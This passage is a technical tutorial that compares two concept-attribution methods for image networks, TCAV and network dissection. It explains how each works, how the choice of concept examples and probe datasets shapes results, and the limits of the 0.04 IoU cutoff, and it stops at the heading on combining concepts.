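# Concept-attribution methods for neural networks: TCAV and network dissection compared

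## What the two methods measure

Concept-attribution methods relate the numbers inside a trained neural network to concepts, which are properties that a person can name, such as "striped", "lamp" or "object grasped". *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) gives the field's most common definition of a concept: a notion that natural language can describe. A concept need not be one of the outputs the network was trained to produce.

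*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a procedure that attaches concept labels to individual parts of an image network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which estimates how a network's answer would change if its internal state moved towards a concept. Both became the usual points of reference for image networks, and surveys often discuss them together, but the methods measure different things, and a strong result from one does not predict a strong result from the other.

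### Inside a small image classifier

The scene classifier in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) is a convenient example. It was trained on 2.4 million photographs to choose among 205 kinds of place, such as bedroom or art gallery, and is tiny by present standards. Like other convolutional networks, it passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those it receives. The numbers a layer produces for an image are its activations.

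The fifth convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 units, also called channels. Each unit is a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position of a coarse grid over the image. For one photograph, a unit therefore produces a 13 × 13 grid of activations, called its activation map, with high values wherever the pattern occurs. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes the whole layer as a cube, with image positions along two sides and channels along the third, so each activation map is one slice.

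TCAV writes out every number in the cube as one long list instead of slicing it. For conv5, this list has 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 entries. The list is called the activation vector, and it represents the image as a point in a space of 43,264 dimensions. (Some authors use the term only for the 256 numbers at one grid position.) A direction in that space is a set of weights, one per activation, and moving along it means adding a small multiple of each weight to the matching activation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" for directions as well, whereas in network dissection a unit is a single channel.

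A linear classifier is the standard way to find a direction from examples. For instance, it can be trained on activation vectors from striped images and from random ones. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold, and training adjusts the weights to separate the two groups as well as possible. The threshold defines a flat boundary in activation space, and the weights form a vector perpendicular to that boundary. When the classifier is trained to separate examples of a concept from other images, this vector is called the concept activation vector, or CAV.

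A logit is the raw score the network computes for a class before it converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the bedroom logit at conv5 is a list of 43,264 rates, each giving how fast the logit would change if one activation rose and the others stayed fixed. A directional derivative is the rate at which the logit would change if all the activations moved together along a chosen direction. With the direction scaled to length one, it equals the sum of each gradient entry times the corresponding weight of the direction.

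If a layer has only two activations, a gradient of (2, −1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give a directional derivative of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a step of 0.01 along the direction raises the logit by about 0.004. With a gradient of (4, −3), the derivative is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The logit is now more sensitive to each activation, but a small step along this direction leaves the logit almost unchanged. Li points out in *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on TCAV, that the sign of the derivative depends only on the angle between the gradient and the direction. It is positive below 90 degrees and negative above.

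A segmentation mask is a grid the size of the image that marks each pixel as inside or outside some region. Network dissection compares two kinds of mask. A person draws the first kind, for example by outlining every lamp in a photograph. The method makes the second kind by enlarging a unit's activation map to the size of the image and marking the pixels where the activation exceeds a cutoff.

### Decodable, responded to, used

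Saying that a network "has learned" the concept of a lamp may mean any of three things, and much confusion in this literature comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

A lamp is **decodable** from a layer if a classifier that receives the layer's activations can tell images with lamps from images without them. The result depends on both the layer and the classifier. Alain and Bengio made this test popular for deep networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They note that any linear separability in the middle layers is only a by-product of training for separability in the last layer.

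An experiment by Hermann and Lampinen (2020) in *What shapes feature representations?* shows how little decodability can mean. They rendered images of objects with controlled shape, texture and colour, and fed them to AlexNet, an early convolutional network, before any training. A linear classifier decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. On a second set of images, which showed large letters made up of small copies of another letter, both the large and the small letter could be decoded with over 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 4.3%. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so this information was left over from the pixels. After Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify by one property, the others became harder to decode but stayed above chance, although those properties carried no information about the correct answer.

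A linear classifier's failure to decode a property is also weak evidence that the layer lacks it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between whether information is present and whether a linear classifier can use it, since a layer may hold a property in a form that no weighted sum recovers.

A layer responds to a concept when some identifiable part of it is active in the concept's presence and mostly quiet otherwise. In the scene classifier, conv5 unit 13 is active on table lamps. This is more specific than decodability, because a classifier with 43,264 weights can detect lamps by combining many weak signals, while here a single channel must detect them alone. But a unit's response doesn't show how the unit affects later layers. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) started from an earlier finding that removing units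 that respond selectively to one class did not seem to reduce overall accuracy more than removing other units.

A network **uses** a concept if its output depends on it, so that changing the network's internal representation of the concept changes the output. Showing this requires changing the representation, or at least calculating what a change would do. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, a language model, and measured the effect on word prediction. They found that how well a property could be decoded did not correlate with how much the task depended on it.

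Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in a robot controller, a network that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, they used a direction in an early layer's activations to predict how much of a task remained, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). They then shifted the activations along that direction to imitate a later stage of the task. The actions did not move towards those of the later stage, and the shift did not affect the progress readings from the following layers. This result counts only against the one direction and layer they tested; the controller may well keep track of progress in some other way.

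Network dissection tests how individual units respond to concepts. Bau and colleagues state that their measure does not gauge how useful a representation is for telling classes apart.

TCAV is harder to classify because it measures both decodability and a limited form of use. The CAV comes from a linear classifier, and Kim and colleagues use that classifier's accuracy to estimate where in the network a concept becomes available. TCAV then tests whether moving an image's activations slightly along the CAV would increase the logit. It does not measure whether any single unit responds to the concept.

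Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) object in *CRAFT* that TCAV inherits two problems from gradients: a gradient describes a network only in an infinitesimal neighbourhood of one input, and gradients in large vision networks are notoriously noisy. They add that the noise in TCAV grows with the distance between the chosen layer and the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) go further in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* and group CAVs with the methods that generally give no causal evidence about a concept's role.

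That verdict seems right about the concept but a little harsh about the arithmetic. The directional derivative correctly describes the function the network computes, since a small enough step along the concept vector does raise or lower the logit. It is less certain that the vector represents the named concept. If most of the striped examples also show fabric, the classifier may have learned to detect fabric, and the derivative will measure sensitivity to that.

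### What goes in and what comes out

Network dissection takes a trained convolutional network and a dataset in which people have marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues assembled one such dataset, named Broden. The method runs the images forward through the network and compares the regions where each unit is most active with the human annotations for each concept. It scores the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. It trains nothing and computes no gradients. Every unit gets a label and a score, so conv5 yields 256 of each. Good scores look low to a newcomer. Bau and colleagues' project page shows a "dog" unit with an IoU of 0.203 and a "train" unit with 0.293, both from larger scene classifiers. The output doesn't measure how a unit affects the network's class predictions. If every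 weight leading from unit 13 towards the bedroom logit were zero, the unit would still be labelled "lamp" with the same score.

TCAV takes a trained network, a layer, a set of images that exemplify a concept, a set of other images for contrast, and a class with images of that class. The network must allow gradients from the chosen layer to the output, but it needs no retraining. Kim and colleagues got usable results for some concepts from only 30 pictures found with a search engine. For each combination of concept, class and layer, TCAV returns the fraction of the class's images for which a small step along the CAV would raise the class's logit. In Li's example, a score of 0.8 for "striped" and "zebra" means that the step would raise the zebra logit for 80% of the zebra images. The score depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity, so a tiny positive sensitivity counts as much as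 a large one. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that stripes make up 80% of the decision, or even that they matter much. The score also does not show which units carry the concept or where in the picture the stripes are.

### Where the methods came from

Network dissection grew out of a surprising result that Zhou and colleagues presented in 2015. They had trained a scene classifier using only the names of places as labels, yet some of its units responded to particular kinds of objects. To find out what each unit responded to, they took the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cut them down to the active regions, and asked crowd workers to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit. In the last convolutional stage they found 15 units for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps, and each lamp unit responded to a different type of lamp.

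The number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared in an annotated set of scene images, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most informative object for telling scenes apart. This suggests that the detectors arise because they help with the task, though a correlation across object types does not establish what any one unit contributes. The success was also partial, as 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects.

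Crowd workers are slow to name units, and their free-form answers are hard to compare between networks. Bau and colleagues still named units, but replaced the workers with a fixed set of images with labelled pixels. They had a similar objection to the pictures that other researchers were generating to visualise units, because someone still has to interpret them.

TCAV came out of dissatisfaction with saliency maps, the heatmaps that mark which pixels of an image most affect a classification. Like TCAV, basic saliency maps use gradients, in their case of a logit with respect to each pixel. A common complaint, made by Fel and colleagues, is that the maps show which parts of an image a model relies on but not what it detects there. In their example, a standard classifier labels a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The heatmap highlights a region but doesn't explain the mistake.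 Their concept-based analysis points to "dirt" and "ski pants", which are common in training photographs of people clearing snow.

Kim and colleagues also objected that a saliency map covers only one image, so anyone who wants a conclusion about a class has to look through many maps and form an impression. The user cannot choose which concept to test. If the ears are brighter in one cat's map than in another's, it is still unclear how much ears matter for "cat". Kim and colleagues cited evidence that some maps look much the same for a trained network and for one with random weights, and in their own test, people did poorly at reading such maps.

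TCAV and saliency maps both use derivatives of a class logit. A saliency map measures how sensitive the logit is to each pixel, while TCAV measures how sensitive it is to a direction in a layer's activation space, learned from examples of a concept. TCAV then reports the fraction of inputs in the class for which this sensitivity is positive.

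## Defining the concept: examples, pixel labels or words

Both methods require someone to define a concept, such as "striped" or "lamp", before measuring it. TCAV defines a concept with example images, and network dissection defines it with image regions that annotators have outlined and named. The same network can give different results under a different definition, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how the concept was defined.

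### Examples, and what to contrast them with

A TCAV user collects images that show the concept (positives) and images that don't (negatives). Neither set has to come from the network's training data. Kim and colleagues used sets of 30 pictures and found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier synthetic images of dumbbells, which showed an arm holding the weight.

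The negatives usually get less thought than the positives, but they shape the CAV just as much. This is easiest to see in the simplest kind of CAV, which is the average activation vector of the positives minus the average of the negatives:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept activation vectors* that ridge regression, a common linear classifier, gives nearly the same direction under strong regularisation. They warn that a CAV can depend heavily on the rather arbitrary choice of negative examples.

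Suppose a layer has only two activations, one that rises with stripes and one that rises with any repeating pattern. Striped images average (0.9, 0.8), random photographs (0.1, 0.2), and dotted or meshed fabrics (0.1, 0.8). With random photographs as negatives, the CAV for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6). This CAV mixes stripes with other repeating patterns, so a class that depends only on repeating patterns would look sensitive to stripes. With dotted and meshed fabrics as negatives, the CAV is (0.8, 0), which has no repeating-pattern component.

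Kim and colleagues call the second kind a relative CAV. They used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, including the one on stripes and zebras. The negatives for "striped" in that experiment were the dotted and meshed images, so the result is about stripes relative to dots and mesh. A relative score can't show whether a class depends on either concept in absolute terms. For example, the score could favour stripes even if both stripes and dots lowered the logit, as long as stripes lowered it less.

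Other researchers have tried to do without the arbitrary negatives. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) uses only vectors between pairs of distinct concepts. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes a variant that averages the positives and ignores the negatives, but the average then also contains whatever all photographs have in common.

The choice of negative examples affects how accurate the concept classifiers are. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and built CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, with 70 images per concept. The concept classifiers reached only 50–65% accuracy on test images when the negatives were random images, but 60–75% when the negatives were images that experts had marked as lacking the feature.

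The better classifiers had a different problem, because their CAVs for opposite concepts often resembled each other more than any other CAV. Nicolson and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular structures, and zero or less with those for every other concept. They suspect that the shared negative examples cause this, which fits the formula above, since both vectors contain the same −μ₋. Both CAVs may partly represent "has visible vessels". A relative CAV, trained on regular against irregular structures, would probably isolate regularity better.

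Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores. Yet the scores had looked plausible with both kinds of negative examples. They were high for irregular features in the malignant class, as a doctor would expect, so a plausible score is poor evidence that the examples were good.

Examples can also all show the concept in the same part of the image. In a synthetic dataset, Nicolson and colleagues found that positive examples with stripes only on the left produced a CAV for stripes on the left. Their melanoma CAV for "dark borders" relied mostly on the top of the image, and randomly flipping the example images improved its accuracy.

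### Broden and its labelled pixels

Network dissection normally takes its concepts from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. Bau and colleagues built it by combining five existing image collections and adding colour names automatically. The labels fall into six categories.

| Category | Classes | Source | Average images per class | Label covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE | 38 | Whole image |
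| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 | Pixels |
| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 | Pixels |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | Pixels |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | Whole image |
| Colour | 11 | Generated automatically | 59,250 | Pixels |

The class counts add up to 1,376, but *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives a total of 1,197, which later papers repeat.

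The source collections name things differently, so Bau and colleagues merged their labels until each class corresponded to one English word. They joined labels that shared a synonym, dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". They kept only labels with at least ten images. A pixel can carry several labels, so one that Pascal-Part marks as "left front cat leg" counts in Broden as "cat", as "leg" and, if the fur is black, as "black". Because the labels omit position, no unit can receive the label "left leg", even if it responds only to left legs.

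Scenes and textures have no outlines, so the mask for "bedroom" is the entire photograph. If a unit is active on only a tenth of each bedroom picture, its overlap score (IoU) with "bedroom" cannot exceed 0.1, even if it is inactive on all other pictures. A lamp unit does not have this limit, because the mask for "lamp" covers only the lamp. Scores for scenes and objects are therefore hard to compare.

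### How the two groundings differ

TCAV can test any concept for which someone can find a few dozen pictures, and each picture needs only a yes-or-no label. Broden has a fixed vocabulary, and outlining objects in tens of thousands of photographs takes a lot of work, although the labels can then be reused for every unit of every network. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed names for units freely, and on average 25% of the concepts it found were missing from predefined vocabularies.

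With TCAV, the analyst defines the concept by choosing examples. This suits a doctor or an auditor with a specific question, but it makes results from different analysts hard to compare, and it lets someone keep adjusting the examples until the expected answer appears. In network dissection, the annotators and the people who merged their labels have already defined the concepts, so two networks are tested against the same definitions. The pixel labels also show where a concept is in the picture, while an ordinary TCAV example shows only that it is there somewhere.

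A concept can also be defined in words. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) start from a phrase such as "photo of a person smiling" and use a model trained on images and text together to retrieve matching pictures and find the relevant region. This needs no labelled concept data, but the concept's meaning then comes from the image-text model, along with its biases. Tokas and colleagues note that such models can give similar vectors to "baldness" and "male", and add a correction step to separate them.

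### Missing concepts and unintended features

If a unit responds to something that Broden lacks, network dissection may give it the nearest available label. Bau and colleagues report a unit that a person had described as "horizontal lines" but their method labelled "crosswalk". The method may instead give such a unit a low score, so a low score doesn't show that a unit has no clear meaning. TCAV gives no information about concepts that nobody tested, so a high score for stripes doesn't rule out that another concept matters more.

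An unintended feature shared by the examples is harder to notice. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were all pinstripes, probably because of the suits in the example photographs.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how common this problem is, using 148 kinds of object from Broden and a standard image classifier, ResNet50. For each object, they trained a linear classifier on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected false positives, such as 50 pictures without horses that the first classifier labelled as horses, and trained a second classifier to separate these from other pictures without horses. Although none of their training images contained the object, these second classifiers detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones.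 The two kinds of CAV had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet".

In another test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones. The ordinary classifiers' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the drop may have occurred because cut-and-paste pictures look unnatural, but a classifier that had mainly learned the object should have done better.

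Pixel labels help here. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also trained CAVs to match the outlines of the objects, and the performance of these CAVs fell much less when the background changed, from 63% to 59%. But they were worse at ordinary detection and tended to pick up textures, such as shiny metal for "car". Network dissection is also less likely to mistake grass for a horse, because a unit that is active on grass overlaps little with the horse's outline. However, pixel labels can't separate features that occupy the same pixels. If nearly all the bright blobs in the dataset are lamps, a unit for bright blobs will be labeled a lamp unit.

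### The same network with different labelled data

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much the results depend on the probe dataset, the labelled images that define the concepts. They applied both methods to a ResNet18 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, first using ADE20K (19,733 images) and then Pascal (10,103 images), both of which are parts of Broden.

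*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023) applied network dissection with two datasets, ADE20K and Pascal, and 123 units scored above the usual cutoff on both. The main text reports that 60 of these units got very different labels from the two datasets, but the full table in the supplement marks 69. For example, unit 239 is "pool table" according to ADE20K and "horse" according to Pascal, and unit 257 is "tent" in one and "bus" in the other.

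Ramaswamy and colleagues think these units do not simply respond to both concepts, because only 7 of the 69 scored above the cutoff for both labels. But missing labels probably weaken this check. In their table, every score for "bus" and "airplane" on ADE20K is exactly zero, even for units labelled "car" using ADE20K, where the names for these concepts are "autobus" and "plane". Some of the units may therefore respond to both concepts. Either way, someone who relied on one dataset would have seen only one of the two labels.

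For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one CAV on ADE20K and another on Pascal for each of 32 fairly common concepts. The classifiers worked well, with an average AUC (the chance of ranking a random image with the concept above one without it) of 92% on ADE20K and 88% on Pascal. But the two CAVs for the same concept had little in common, with cosine similarities ranging from −0.024 for "rock" to 0.267 for "ceiling". The 32 values average 0.087, although the average in the paper's main text is 0.078.

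Two random directions in this layer, which has 512 activations, typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the agreement is slight. The experiment has no baseline showing how much CAVs trained on two halves of the same dataset would differ. They might also differ a good deal, because many weightings can separate the same images. Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared only the vectors, and very different vectors can still produce similar TCAV scores.

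They blame the content of the datasets. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20K images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room. A third, simpler method, which predicts the network's answer from the concept labels, was just as unstable. It explained "hockey arena" by the concepts grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when using ADE20K, and by plaything and road when using Pascal. To estimate how well each dataset matched the network's training data, they retrained the network's last layer on that dataset's images to reproduce the network's original answers. The retrained network reproduced 75.7% of the answers on ADE20K and 63.7% on Pascal.

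**Learnability.** Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" makes sense only if the network can recognise toilets at least as easily as bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers for the Broden concepts on the features of an existing network and scored them by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks the right images first. The median was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For a dataset of birds, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for classes. The five concepts that a related method ranked highest for "bathroom" were all harder to learn than "bathroom" itself.

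The comparison is somewhat unfair to the concepts because the scene scores come from a network trained to classify scenes on a huge dataset, while the concept scores come from a linear classifier trained on far fewer examples. A low concept score may reflect scarce labels as much as a difficult concept, but it is still a good reason to distrust an explanation built on that concept.

**Number of concepts.** Ramaswamy and colleagues also recruited 125 people online. Most saw photographs with a list of concepts, ticked the concepts they could see, and guessed which of four scenes the network had predicted. Others saw example images instead of concepts.

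| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

When asked which length they preferred, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The recommended limit of 32 is based on this result. It reflects what people will tolerate more than what they can understand, since correct guesses hardly changed between 8 and 32. The limit applies to explanations that add up many concepts at once, whereas network dissection can search 1,197 concepts and still show the reader one label per unit.

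Later results fit the advice to choose a probe dataset close to the training data. Tokas and colleagues compared TCAV with a direct test, in which they hid the concept in each image and recorded the change in the network's output. The rank correlation between the two was 0.19 to 0.32, depending on the network, for face classifiers with concept examples from the same collection of faces. It was only 0.03 to 0.12 for classifiers of everyday scenes with examples from Broden. The two tasks differ in other ways, and hiding an object is not the same as taking a small step along a CAV, so the data mismatch can be only part of the reason.

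### A checklist for building a concept set

1. Write down the contrast as well as the concept: "striped, as opposed to dotted or meshed" or "striped, as opposed to any photograph". Choose the negatives to match.
2. Take images that resemble the network's training data in subject, framing and quality.
3. Vary everything except the concept. Positives should differ in background, colour and position, and the negatives should include the same backgrounds without the concept. Random flips help if position is irrelevant.
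4. Look through both sets by eye. Remove negatives that contain the concept, and check what a ready-made label actually covers.
5. Start with 50 or more images per side if you can. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that ordinary CAV classifiers kept improving up to 250, the most they tried.
6. Measure accuracy on held-out images. Kim and colleagues used a test set a third the size of the training set. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, guessing gives 50%, and Nicolson and colleagues put typical CAV classifiers at 80–95%. Drop a concept that stays near chance. A high figure is only a minimum requirement, as the horse-free horse classifiers show.
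7. Repeat the accuracy test on difficult images, such as horses on a beach or objects on swapped backgrounds.
8. Sort unrelated images by their similarity to the CAV, and look at both ends of the list for pinstripes and other surprises.
9. Train the CAV again with different negatives and, if possible, with positives from another source. Report the results for each version.
10. For network dissection, check that the vocabulary contains the concepts you expect to find, under one name each, and note which labels cover whole images.
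11. Show readers fewer than 32 concepts in any one explanation.

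## Running network dissection on a layer

To label the units of a layer, network dissection compares the mask of every unit k with the mask of every concept c.

### The procedure

1. Run every image x through the network and keep each unit's activation map, A_k(x).
2. For each unit, find the threshold T_k that its activations exceed at 0.5% of all grid positions in all images: P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005. A conv5 unit produces 169 activations per image. Over 10,000 images that makes 1,690,000, of which 8,450 lie above T_k.
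3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the annotation mask. The method uses bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between neighbouring grid values with weighted averages. Call the result S_k(x).
4. Turn the enlarged map into a mask, M_k(x), by marking the pixels where S_k(x) ≥ T_k.
5. Compare this mask with the annotators' mask for the concept, L_c(x), over the whole dataset:

   IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

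6. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU. Bau and colleagues call the unit a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04.
7. Count the different labels among the layer's detectors. Bau and colleagues use this number of "unique detectors" as the layer's interpretability score. Six lamp detectors add only one to it.

Each unit has its own threshold, so units with weak and strong activations have masks of about the same total size. If a unit passes 0.04 for several concepts, the method keeps only the best-scoring one. Bau and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet, a 2014 image network, that responds to both horses and dogs, but a single label would name only one of them.

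The sums in step 5 skip images that have no label in the concept's category. Broden's texture photographs, for example, have no object labels, so a unit's activation on a lamp in one of them would otherwise count as a false positive for the concept "lamp".

### A worked example

Suppose the dataset has three small images, all with some object labels, and the concept is "lamp". The numbers are pixel counts.

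| Image | Unit's mask | Lamp mask | Shared | Covered by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 15 | 4 | 20 |

The IoU is 4/20 = 0.20. The score is lower because the unit marks three pixels in a picture without a lamp and misses the lamp in the third picture.

The IoU is the total intersection area over all the images divided by the total union area. A common mistake is to compute an IoU for each image and average them, which here gives (4/12 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.11. The average gives every image equal weight, so one stray pixel in a picture without lamps lowers the score as much as missing a large lamp entirely. An image's IoU is also undefined when both masks are empty.

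If the second image had no object labels at all, the method would leave it out, and the IoU would rise to 4/17 = 0.24.

### The ceiling on IoU

The 0.5% threshold limits how high a score can go. Let m be the share of all pixels that the unit's mask covers and p the share that the concept covers. The shared area cannot be larger than the smaller region, and the area covered by either cannot be smaller than the larger region, so

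IoU ≤ min(m, p) / max(m, p).

When m = 0.5% of the pixels are marked and the concept covers 5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.005/0.05 = 0.1, even if every marked pixel lies on the concept. An IoU of 1 is possible only if the concept covers exactly 0.5% of the pixels.

The last column below gives the fraction q of a unit's mask that must lie on the concept for the IoU to reach the 0.04 cutoff. The shared area is qm, so IoU = qm / (m + p − qm). Setting the IoU to 0.04 and solving for q gives the values in the column.

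| Concept's share of pixels | Highest possible IoU | Share of marked pixels on the concept at IoU 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |

A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can therefore never have a detector.

These figures assume that the images labelled for a category are typical of the whole dataset. The threshold comes from all the images, but the IoU uses only those with labels in the concept's category. Suppose texture photographs make up a tenth of the dataset and all of a unit's marked pixels fall in them. The mask then covers 5% of the pixels in those photographs, and a texture that covers the same percentage could reach an IoU of 1 instead of 0.1. The enlargement in step 3 also changes m slightly, because averaging flattens sharp peaks.

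### What the method found

Bau and colleagues first checked the labels against human judgement on an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of place. They showed crowd workers 15 images per unit with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the regions. A unit counted as interpretable if the workers accepted a description that people had written for it earlier. The workers then judged network dissection's labels for the interpretable units, and a second group judged the human descriptions again for comparison. In a longer account of the method, Zhou and colleagues sorted the units by type of concept.

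| Layer | Interpretable units | Colour | Texture | Object | Human labels accepted | Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

Colours and textures dominated the early layers, and objects dominated the later ones. Network dissection did best at conv5, where the workers accepted 75% of its object labels, compared with 90% of the human descriptions. They accepted only 39% of its texture labels at that layer, compared with 96% of the human descriptions. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to Broden, whose colours and textures could describe only a minority of the units.

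The percentages leave out units that people could not describe, such as 62 of the 256 at conv5. The workers also saw only the strongest activations. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object to this kind of test in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* because it does not show whether the label also fits weaker activations, or whether other pictures of the concept activate the unit.

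Bau and colleagues then compared the last convolutional layers of different networks by their number of unique detectors. With DenseNet, which Zhou and colleagues added, the order from most to fewest was ResNet, DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues suggest that deeper networks are more interpretable. But the count also favours layers with many units, and ResNet's last layer has 2,048 while AlexNet's has 256. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first. Widening AlexNet's conv5 to 768 units also produced many more unique detectors at nearly the same accuracy, although going to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more.

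Networks trained on scenes had many more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by object. A scene contains many objects, so object detectors may be more useful for recognising it. Broden's vocabulary probably also contributes, because it has many names for furniture and parts of buildings but few for the animal species common in ImageNet.

Self-supervised networks learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs. These networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it never receives colour as input. A network that Zhou and colleagues trained to write captions developed many object detectors.

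Three AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors. But removing dropout, which switches off random units during training, led to more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, reduced the number of detectors considerably, even though accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to spread a concept over several units, an effect like that of the random rotations they also tested. This explanation must be incomplete, since ResNet and DenseNet both use batch normalisation and had the most unique detectors.

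Zhou and colleagues also tracked units while retraining networks on a new task. When they retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of its 256 conv5 units kept their label. For all but 8 of the 117 units that changed, the old and new concepts were visually similar in some way, most often in shape or texture. One unit changed from white dogs to waterfalls, so it may respond to a visual pattern more than to waterfalls.

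### The dispute over the 0.04 cutoff

Freiesleben (2023) argues in the philosophical review *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that the numbers behind these results are weak. He calls the 0.04 cutoff surprisingly low and notes that Bau and colleagues do not justify it. Even the best units they show reach an IoU of only about 0.3, which he reads as a 30% match between the unit and the concept. In ResNet, few units pass the cutoff, and only about a quarter of the concepts have a detector. Up to 37 units share the label "airplane". He also objects that the method does not test the effect of removing a unit.

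Bau and colleagues wrote that a different cutoff changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the order of the networks stable. They give no figures for this, but it is plausible because every unit's mask covers about 0.5% of the pixels and every network is tested on the same concepts. The highest possible score for a given concept is therefore about the same for all of them.

The ceiling on IoU also weakens Freiesleben's reading of the best scores, because a unit can match a concept much better than its IoU suggests. For a concept that covers 1% of the pixels, the highest possible IoU is 0.5, and an IoU of 0.3 means that 69% of the unit's marked pixels lie on the concept.

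He has a stronger case against the cutoff itself. At an IoU of 0.04, a unit labelled with a concept that covers 10% of the pixels has 81% of its marked pixels on the concept. If the concept covers only 0.5%, the figure is 8%, so 92% of the unit's strongest activations are somewhere else. Even 8% is about fifteen times what randomly placed pixels would give, but "detector" is too strong a word for such a unit. (Since the method picks the best of more than a thousand labels, beating random placement is also a low bar.)

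The stable order of networks therefore supports comparisons between them, but not the label of any single unit. Anyone who reports a label should give three numbers: its IoU, the share of pixels that the concept covers, and the share of the unit's marked pixels that lie on the concept. The last is easy to compute from the same masks as the IoU and much easier to interpret.

### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

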